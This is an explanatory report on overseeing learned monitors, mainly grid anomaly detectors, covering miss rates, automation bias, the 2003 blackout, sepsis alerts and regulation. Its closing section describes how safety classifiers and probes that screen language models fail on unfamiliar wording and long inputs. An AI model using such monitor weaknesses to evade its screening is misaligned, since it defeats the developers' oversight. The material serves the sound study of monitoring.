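Silence is evidence that the grid is healthy, but its strength depends on how often the detector misses faults. If p is the share of periods that contain a serious fault, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate, then:

chance of a fault during silence = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose one period in 1,000 contains a serious fault and the false alarm rate is 1%. The table shows the results over 100,000 periods for a familiar kind of fault, which the detector misses 10% of the time, and for a novel kind, which it misses 90% of the time.

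| | Familiar fault | Novel fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Quiet periods | 98,911 | 98,991 |
| Quiet periods that contain a fault | 10 | 90 |
| Chance of a fault during silence | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Before looking at the screen, the operator should put the chance of a fault at 0.1%. Silence lowers this to about 0.01% if the fault is familiar, but hardly changes it if the fault is novel. The operator can't tell these cases apart from the quiet screen, and counting alarms helps little. If each period lasts a minute, the detector raises about 16 alarms a day with familiar faults and only about one fewer with novel ones.

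In practice, a grid has both familiar and novel faults. If a tenth of the 100 serious faults in the table are novel, the detector misses nine of the 90 familiar faults and nine of the ten novel ones, so novel faults make up half of those it misses. An operator looking for faults when no alarm has sounded therefore faces a harder mix than the grid produces overall.

A new detector can reduce the chance of finding a novel fault if operators respond by checking less. Suppose that operators working alone find half of all serious faults, including half of those the detector would miss. Once they have the detector, they might check as before, or so little that they find only a tenth of the faults it misses.

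| Arrangement | Familiar faults found | Novel faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 50% | 50% |
| Detector, and operators who check as before | 95% | 55% |
| Detector, and operators who check much less | 91% | 19% |

Cutting back on checks lowers the detection rate for familiar faults by only four percentage points, which may seem acceptable given the time it saves. But it leaves the grid worse protected against novel faults than it was without the detector. Because most faults are familiar, the utility's overall record would still improve.

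### The missing alarms of August 14, 2003

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled before the 2003 blackout. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators took the silence to mean that the system was in a satisfactory state. The software was not a learned detector, but operators who use one must also decide what the absence of alarms means.

The company's computer staff knew that something was wrong. Between 14:20 and 14:25, some remote terminals stopped working, and each failure automatically paged them. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed. A backup server took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. The staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. They believed they had fixed the problem and didn't ask the control room whether alarms had come back, but the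 alarm program was still frozen. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42, about a minute after the third line had shut off for good.

The control room had its own signs that something was wrong. While the servers were down, the paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Callers from neighbouring companies, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre asked about lines that seemed to have tripped. The operators discounted these reports after comparing them with the outdated information on their screens. One operator's log has an entry marked 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

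The operators did not know that the alarms had stopped, so they had no reason to check the individual displays by hand. The displays still showed valid readings, although checking them would have been slow and it would have been hard to pick the right screens.

One control room in the blackout took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, but at MISO, which oversaw the region, the alarms worked and operators missed them. The alarms identified only the breakers that had opened, so an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO didn't learn that the first of the three lines had tripped until it reviewed its breaker log that evening.

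NERC traces the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists as one deficiency that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. The alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, so the company had some warning.

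An operator relying on a learned detector that misses a novel fault would have fewer clues than FirstEnergy's operators, who could at least have noticed that the routine alarms had stopped. The detector in the earlier example raises about 14 false alarms a day. If they come at random, any given 90-minute stretch has about a 40% chance of containing none, so an operator could not infer much from such a gap. A detector that cannot detect one kind of fault would also keep raising its usual alarms about everything else, and there might be no gap to notice.

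### Experiments with aids that fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment from the Berlin Institute of Technology that separates the effects of a missing alarm from those of a wrong diagnosis. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could open the underlying readings at any time to check the aid, but they also had two other tasks.

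All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them also saw the aid fail twice to raise an alarm for a real fault. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The table shows the share of students in each group who made the error.

| Failure of the aid | Warned only | Warned, and had met misses in training |
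|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

A warning alone did little to help students catch the first fault the alarm missed. After that miss, students who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had experienced misses in training. The students who had experienced misses also checked more during quiet periods, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. The analysis included 23 students, so one person's result could shift a group's percentage by eight to ten points, but the gap between the groups at the first miss was far larger.

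Experiencing the aid's misses did not protect the students from being misled by its wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did no extra checking while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust only the function that failed them, so an operator who has dealt with hundreds of a detector's false alarms may be no more suspicious of its silence.

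Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, later tested 88 students on a newer version of the simulator. Some students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Among those who had not met a failure before, 20.4% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Both rates are far below the 74% in the previous study. The students also checked far more, opening over 90% of the relevant readings on average, compared with about 60% in the previous study. Automation bias evidently has no fixed rate that a utility could apply to its own control room.

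Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although five of them had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A utility that logs which screens its operators open would record all five as having checked the diagnosis.

The evidence on how reliance changes with time is mixed. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had seen five correct diagnoses before the failure and those who had seen 20. By contrast, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people increasingly over-relied on an AI system that recommended decisions, even when they used it only in short sessions over a longer period. Both experiments were far shorter than the years a grid operator might spend with a detector that has never visibly failed.

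Most of these participants were students, but studies have found similar errors among professionals. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. The effect was larger in a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. In that study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

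Other studies suggest that automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. The other three studies of such experts did find bias, but much less of it. The radiologists were also experts on a familiar task, so expertise does not always prevent the bias, but studies of participants with no stake in the task probably overstate the problem for a control room.

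Recent experiments have come closer to real control rooms. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated a formaldehyde plant and divided participants into four groups of 23, with support ranging from an unfiltered alarm list to an AI system. The participants had a mean age of 25, and many were master's students. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a similar simulator with an AI that could give the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. This could give operators more time, but it also means they get both the warning and the explanation from the same system.

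There is less evidence from power grids. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, added a machine-learning assistant to a simulation of contingency analysis and measured trust and workload. Their results come from one pilot participant, which is enough to try out a method but not to estimate how often operators would follow bad advice.

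### Whether operators would notice

NERC expects complacency to develop gradually in control rooms as operators who find an AI tool reliable stop checking it. No single decision marks the change, so a supervisor might not notice it.

In NERC's survey, 53% of those who answered the question said they would know when an AI tool was failing, and 47% said they would not. If all 47 respondents answered, that is 25 people against 22. These answers measure confidence, not ability. Someone who would notice a tool freezing or producing nonsense may still not notice when a detector runs normally but misses a new kind of fault.

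Tests can measure situational awareness more directly. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) trained operators from four utilities, the trainer stopped at intervals to ask them about the simulated grid. An operator who feels well informed but can't say which lines are heavily loaded has lost situational awareness, whatever the alarms show.

### Explanations, training and human review

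Explanations can make a system's bad advice more persuasive, even though they are commonly proposed as a way to help operators judge when to believe the system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

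*Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended steering left or right. On the eight trials where its recommendation was the worse choice, people followed it 60.6% of the time if they could see how it worked and 51.3% if they could not. The difference is not statistically significant, and the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about 26. Participants accepted correct advice more often (75.3%) than wrong advice (56.6%), so they weren't following the aid blindly, but seeing how it worked did not clearly help them tell the two apart.

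Explanations come with alarms, so operators get none when a detector misses a fault. The detector could also display the reasons for its low scores, but nothing would prompt an operator to read them when the grid appears normal.

Training has better support, provided that it includes failures. The Berlin students who had encountered missed faults in training handled the first one in the test much better, whereas the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Instruction can also help. In a flight simulation described in *Check the box!*, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than a control group. In another simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

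But an instructor can rehearse only the failures that someone has thought of. Practice with a stuck meter may not prepare an operator for the simultaneous loss of several data centres. The Berlin experiments also suggest that training on false alarms or wrong diagnoses won't prepare operators for faults that raise no alarm, so training would need to include those faults too.

Adding a second operator helps less than one might expect. In the same flight simulation that tested instruction, crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. When a shared screen shows no alarms, both operators have the same reason to relax, and each may assume the other is checking.

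Having a person review every output would address the problem in principle, but it takes too much time. Knuckey (2026), in *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, an opinion column mostly about language models, writes that if people must verify every output, "the efficiency case collapses". Pilots interviewed for *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* rejected a duty to check everything, though they also said they would not trust an AI system blindly.

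Reviewing silence would take even more time than reviewing advice. A detector that checks one window a minute produces about 1,440 results a day, nearly all of them quiet. If an operator needed ten minutes to verify each one, the work would take 240 hours a day, or ten people working around the clock.

Operators can instead check at fixed intervals, whether or not there has been an alarm, as the half-hourly Real-time Assessment already requires. A meter stuck at zero would still be stuck at the next check, and operators could find it by comparing its reading with one from another source. But a cascade that lasts 24 seconds would almost certainly begin and end between two checks.

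## How to oversee a learned monitor

Checks at fixed intervals prompt operators to look for problems even when no alarm has sounded. How thorough these checks need to be depends on how reliably the absence of an alarm indicates that nothing is wrong, which operators cannot determine from the detector's output alone.

### When silence counts as evidence

The evidence so far supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

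1. A measured miss rate applies only to conditions like those of the test, as the gas pipeline study by Kus and colleagues showed.
2. Some of the most harmful events are unlike anything in the test. Before April 2025, for example, no European blackout had been driven by high voltage.
3. A detector that can't recognise an event stays silent, just as it does when the grid is healthy.
4. Silence is therefore evidence against a particular kind of event only if there is a separate reason to think the detector would have caught it.

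Engineers often don't know which miss rate applies. An engineer who thinks miss rates of 10% and 90% are equally likely should use their average, 50%, so the detector's silence roughly halves the odds of a fault. Silence from an untested detector is therefore some evidence against a fault, but much weaker evidence than the advertised miss rate suggests.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Overgrown trees and frozen software, both familiar problems, contributed to the 2003 blackout, and many new events, such as the 2026 eclipse, do no harm. But the argument depends only on novel faults accounting for a large share of the expected damage. Suppose a utility has 100 familiar faults a year, misses 10% of them, and loses €100,000 on each miss, or €1 million a year. It also has one novel fault every ten years, which it has a 90% chance of missing, and a miss costs €50 million. Missed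 novel faults therefore cost an average of €4.5 million a year, although the utility's overall miss rate is still about 10%. If novel faults caused only small losses, the utility could reasonably worry less about them.

A reason to trust a monitor doesn't have to come from a test. A voltage alarm set at 430 kV will sound at 440 kV whatever pushed the voltage up, provided the meter and the software work. An engineer can see this by reading the rule. Nobody can read a neural network's weights in the same way, so engineers usually have to test its competence.

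### Objections to the argument

One-class detectors need no examples of faults, but they learn what is normal from a limited range of conditions, so a heat wave can mislead them too. GeCo's results on SWaT are good evidence that it detects attacks that disturb the relations between sensors, but weak evidence about whether it detects faults that preserve those relations.

A residual test, which compares meter readings with a network model based on physical laws, is a better answer. Power balance holds on the hottest day on record as well as on an ordinary one, so an engineer can work out which errors the test will catch without having seen them before. The first premise does not limit the test as long as the network model is correct. But the test detects only disagreement between the readings and the model, so it misses a real plant trip or an error that all the meters share.

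Retraining updates a detector with recent grid data. That data has no examples of events that have not happened yet, and if it includes a developing fault, the detector may learn to treat the fault as normal.

People can catch faults that a detector misses, but only if they check without being prompted. Wills advises in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* that operators should know when an AI system is producing unreliable results. Operators have no way to know this when a detector misses a fault without showing any sign of trouble. In the Berlin experiment, a general warning that the aid might fail did little to help.

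### Warnings outside the training range

Most detectors have two outputs, alarm and no alarm. A range warning adds a third output for conditions in which operators can't rely on the detector. Separate software produces this warning by comparing current conditions with the training data.

In the earlier example of a substation in a heat wave, operators with a range warning would have known that the load forecast was not valid at 38 °C and could have checked the load another way.

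A warning that the detector's answer is unreliable should depend on whether the context is unusual, such as the temperature or which lines are in service. It should not depend on the reading being judged, because an unusual reading may be a fault, which is the detector's job to find. The detector's own score is a poor substitute for this check. Bouman and Heskes found that some autoencoders reproduced inputs unlike their training data almost perfectly, which would give those inputs low anomaly scores.

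Checking each input separately would miss unusual combinations. A standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how inputs vary together. For two inputs that are a and b standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ between them, the distance d is given by:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from the average, d, is 2.1, which is unremarkable. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, d is 8.9, although neither temperature is extreme on its own.

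Range warnings can also be false alarms. If a detector has 40 independent inputs and each leaves its range 0.1% of the time, at least one will be out of range in 3.9% of windows. At one window a minute, that is 56 warnings a day. The software also can't warn about changes in anything it doesn't receive as input, such as the control settings that made data centres disconnect together.

### Tests on withheld kinds of anomaly

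Engineers can estimate how a detector will handle new faults by withholding one kind of fault at a time from its training, as Kus and colleagues did with attacks. A detector that catches all seven withheld kinds could still, at the 95% confidence level, fail on up to 35% of kinds (because 0.65⁷ is about 0.05). Thousands more recordings of the same seven would not narrow this range, because the sample size is the number of kinds. The calculation also assumes that the next new kind will resemble those seven as much as they resemble one another, which nobody can guarantee.

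Grid operators can also withhold data by date. For example, they could train a detector on records up to June 2024 and test it on July 10, when 1,500 MW of data centre demand disappeared. This tests the detector on a real, unexpected event, although engineers who already know about the event may have chosen the detector's inputs with it in mind.

### Scheduled test signals

A test signal is a known fault that software adds to a copy of the live data. The software sends the copy to the detector and checks whether the detector raises an alarm in time. The altered data must never reach the state estimator or any controls, and operators must be able to tell a test alarm from a real one.

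FirstEnergy's alarm software froze on the day of the 2003 blackout. Testing it every half hour would have exposed the failure by about 14:45, 20 minutes before the first of three power lines shut off and almost an hour before an operator told the computer staff.

Test signals can reveal when a detector is still running but performing worse, while a simpler monitor might notice only that it has stopped. If a change in the grid cut the detector's recall on one kind of fault from 90% to 50%, 48 tests a day would produce about 24 alarms instead of 43, and engineers could see the problem within a day.

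The tests can only include known faults, so a detector can pass every test and still miss something new. Engineers must also keep the test signals out of the retraining data, or a one-class detector may learn to treat them as normal.

### A second monitor and a record of misses

A second monitor can catch faults that the first one misses. If the two work independently, engineers can also estimate how many faults both have missed, using the same method ecologists use to count fish. If one monitor finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and k of these are found by both, the total number of faults, including those both missed, is roughly n₁n₂ / k.

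Suppose a detector flags 45 faulty meters in a year, and crews who inspect meters on a fixed schedule find 30. The detector had also flagged 27 of the crews' 30, or 90%, so its 45 are probably about 90% of all the faulty meters. That would make the total about 50. The detector would then have missed about five, of which the crews found three, leaving about two undiscovered.

This works only if the crews choose which meters to inspect without looking at the detector's alarms. It also fails if the detector and the crews miss the same kinds of error. If 20 more meters had an error too small for either to notice, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 50, but the detector's real miss rate would be 25 out of 70, or 36%.

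To replay a missed fault and learn from it, engineers need the detector's inputs, score, threshold and version from that time. An inventory of detectors, such as the one New York has ordered, doesn't contain this information. A detector that checks once a minute produces only 43,200 scores a month, which take up little space, but the raw PMU data behind them take up much more. A utility may have to delete the data from most periods without an alarm before it learns that one of them contained a fault.

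### Control of model updates

A test result applies only to the version engineers tested. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from a security consultancy, warns that a supplier's update can change how a tool behaves without changing the configuration baseline that utilities keep under NERC's standard CIP-010. A supplier may also switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source. None of these changes may ever go through the utility's normal change-approval process.

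An update can make a detector worse in one respect while its overall score improves. Suppose a test set contains 95 common faults and five of a rare kind:

| Version | Common faults caught | Rare faults caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 86 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 90% |
| New | 92 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 92% |

A utility that looked only at overall recall would install the new version and lose all protection against the rare fault. It could instead run both versions on live data for a few weeks, with only the old one connected to the alarms, and investigate the cases where they disagree. Few of those weeks will contain a rare fault, so the utility would still need stored examples of the fault. Refusing all updates wouldn't work either, because the grid would gradually become less like the data the old version learned from.

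### A fallback when the detector is out of range

A range warning or a failed test is useful only if operators know what to do next. They might return to fixed limits, check some readings by hand, or run the grid with a larger safety margin until the detector is reliable again. The screen should show that the detector is out of service, since operators could otherwise take an empty alarm list to mean that the grid is healthy.

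Manual checks are hardest to carry out when operators most need them as a fallback. A heat wave can push many detectors outside their valid range at once, on a day when operators are already busy. Operators may also be out of practice at manual checks. For a cascade that lasts 24 seconds, the only useful fallback is one already in place, such as a relay or a safety margin.

### What official guidance asks for

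The most detailed guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Its advice is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. NERC's standards are also binding, and several address the same issues, although they were not written for learned detectors.

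| Measure | CISA | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range warnings | Set safe operating bounds and detect drift | Enable staff to detect unexpected performance | Check data quality |
| Withheld kinds of anomaly | Know the states in which the system can fail | Declare accuracy | No specific rule |
| Test signals | Evaluate the system regularly | No specific rule | Monitor the alarm processor for failure |
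| Second monitor | Train staff to use alternative sensors | Backups are one way to achieve robustness | No specific rule |
| Records of misses | Log inputs and outputs | Keep logs and report serious incidents | Keep data on activity judged anomalous |
| Model updates | Test outside live operation first | New duties after a substantial modification | Keep a configuration baseline |
| Fallback | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Provide a way to stop the system safely | Assess the grid every 30 minutes, even without the usual tools |

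CISA asks operators to understand how many misses and false alarms to expect, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events. It also warns that people who rely too much on AI may miss safety information if the AI misses it.

Misses get less attention in its own worked example, in which a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed is that a false alarm might lead the company to replace equipment too early. The company asks for reliable detection and few false alarms, and would judge success by a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It sets no limit on missed failures, although a single one could destroy the generator.

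CISA recommends continually updating models with new operating data to reduce both false alarms and missed faults, but this can teach a detector to treat a fault as normal unless someone screens the data first. CISA also recommends returning to non-AI systems when performance falls below a threshold. A utility can't measure the miss rate directly during operation, so it would need test signals or a second monitor to tell when performance has fallen that far.

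### The EU's rules for critical infrastructure

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give grid anomaly detection as an example of a high-risk use when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. The classification applies only to systems used by companies that a member state has formally identified as critical entities. It excludes demand forecasting and software that monitors a grid's network traffic solely for cybersecurity. A detector of false power readings could therefore be high-risk while a detector of forged substation messages is not, even if both are used against the same intruder.

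The draft is less clear about other detectors. It excludes systems that merely inform or support people, as well as patrol robots in heating plants, because the robots can detect a problem but not act on it. A grid detector that alerts an operator can't act on a problem either. The draft treats detecting worn parts as a possible safety function, but excludes a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because other safety systems work independently of it.

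Companies should take such backups into account when they classify a system. This usefully encourages them to install an independent backup, but it could also let a company avoid the high-risk rules by citing a backup it has never tested against the faults the detector is meant to catch.

The rules for these uses apply from December 2, 2027, according to the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They will cover a detector already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An old detector could therefore stay outside the rules for years while the grid around it changes.

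Under the Act, the provider is the company that supplies a system and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 15 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in their environment, but it sets no minimum accuracy and no particular test. A deployer would learn little about novel faults from a single accuracy figure, though Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

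The rules on human oversight deal better with false alarms than with missed anomalies. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, staff must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely. An operator can override a false alarm, but a miss produces nothing that obviously needs overriding. Stopping a detector doesn't make the grid safe either, because a stopped detector raises no alarms, so a safe stop has to include starting the fallback.

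Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also lists duties for deployers. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. ERCOT found that some data errors could go unnoticed for longer than that, so a utility that kept logs only for the minimum period could lose the evidence of a miss before discovering it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must normally tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes.

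Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. They would usually not have to report a miss that an operator catches in time, although it reveals the same weakness in the detector. Providers must also keep monitoring their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission has until September 2, 2027, three months before the rules apply, to issue guidance on how to do this. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to collect data on near misses.

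### Hospital sepsis alerts

Hospitals have used learned monitors long enough to test parts of this argument. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals installed a model from the medical records company Epic that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported a ROC-AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct.

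The chance of sepsis was 6.6% across all stays and 5.4% among stays without an alert. A doctor who felt reassured by the lack of an alert would have been relying on a difference of about one percentage point.

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that total alerts rose by 43% in the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since the remaining patients were sicker. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The hospital could rely on doctors and nurses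 who were already examining every patient, whereas a grid operator can't inspect every line.

A monitor may also depend on the people meant to back it up. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that Epic's model had a ROC-AUC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the score fell close to 0.5, which is chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs of the doctors' suspicions, such as orders for tests. It was least useful for patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, who most needed a second monitor.

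Another sepsis monitor, TREWS, had better results. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did. The study did not assign patients at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. It also measured what happened after an alert, so it provides little evidence about what it means when the system raises no alert.

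Researchers can count a sepsis model's misses because most cases eventually show up in test results and treatment records, but some of a grid detector's misses are never discovered. However, engineers can use power balance to calculate what a fourth meter should read from the other three, while doctors have no such equation for a patient's temperature.

### Classifiers that screen language models

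Companies that offer large language models use classifiers to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Some of these classifiers are language models themselves, while others, called probes, are much smaller and take as input the numbers the main model calculates while it processes text. If a classifier misses a dangerous request, the conversation continues as if the request were harmless.

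*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did very well on data like their training examples but poorly on other datasets. A simple method that counts short sequences of words did about as well, which suggests that the probes had not learned much about meaning. Further experiments indicated that the probes relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. The detectors in the gas pipeline study had a similar weakness.

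In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that existing designs performed badly when inputs changed from short to long. New designs handled long inputs, but handling other changes well also required more varied training data. Combining probes with a language model that checks some of the cases gave good accuracy with little computation.

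A range warning can flag a request longer than any in the training data, because software can easily measure length. But a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording may have ordinary length and vocabulary, so there may be no simple measurement to trigger a warning.

Developers who monitor language models also have no counterpart to the physical laws that make some grid monitoring reliable in new conditions. No equation separates harmful text from harmless text, and no reference measurement can settle a dispute. People have to decide what counts as harmful, and they sometimes disagree. Engineers can use physics to work out some of what a residual test can detect, but developers have to learn almost everything about a text classifier by testing it.

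Classifiers that monitor AI conversations are much easier to test than grid detectors. Developers can try thousands of held-out requests in a day without endangering anyone, while a utility can't short-circuit its lines to test its detector. Developers can also replay a stored conversation exactly, and they can hold back a doubtful answer for a few seconds while a second classifier checks it, whereas a grid operator can't pause the electricity to check a meter.
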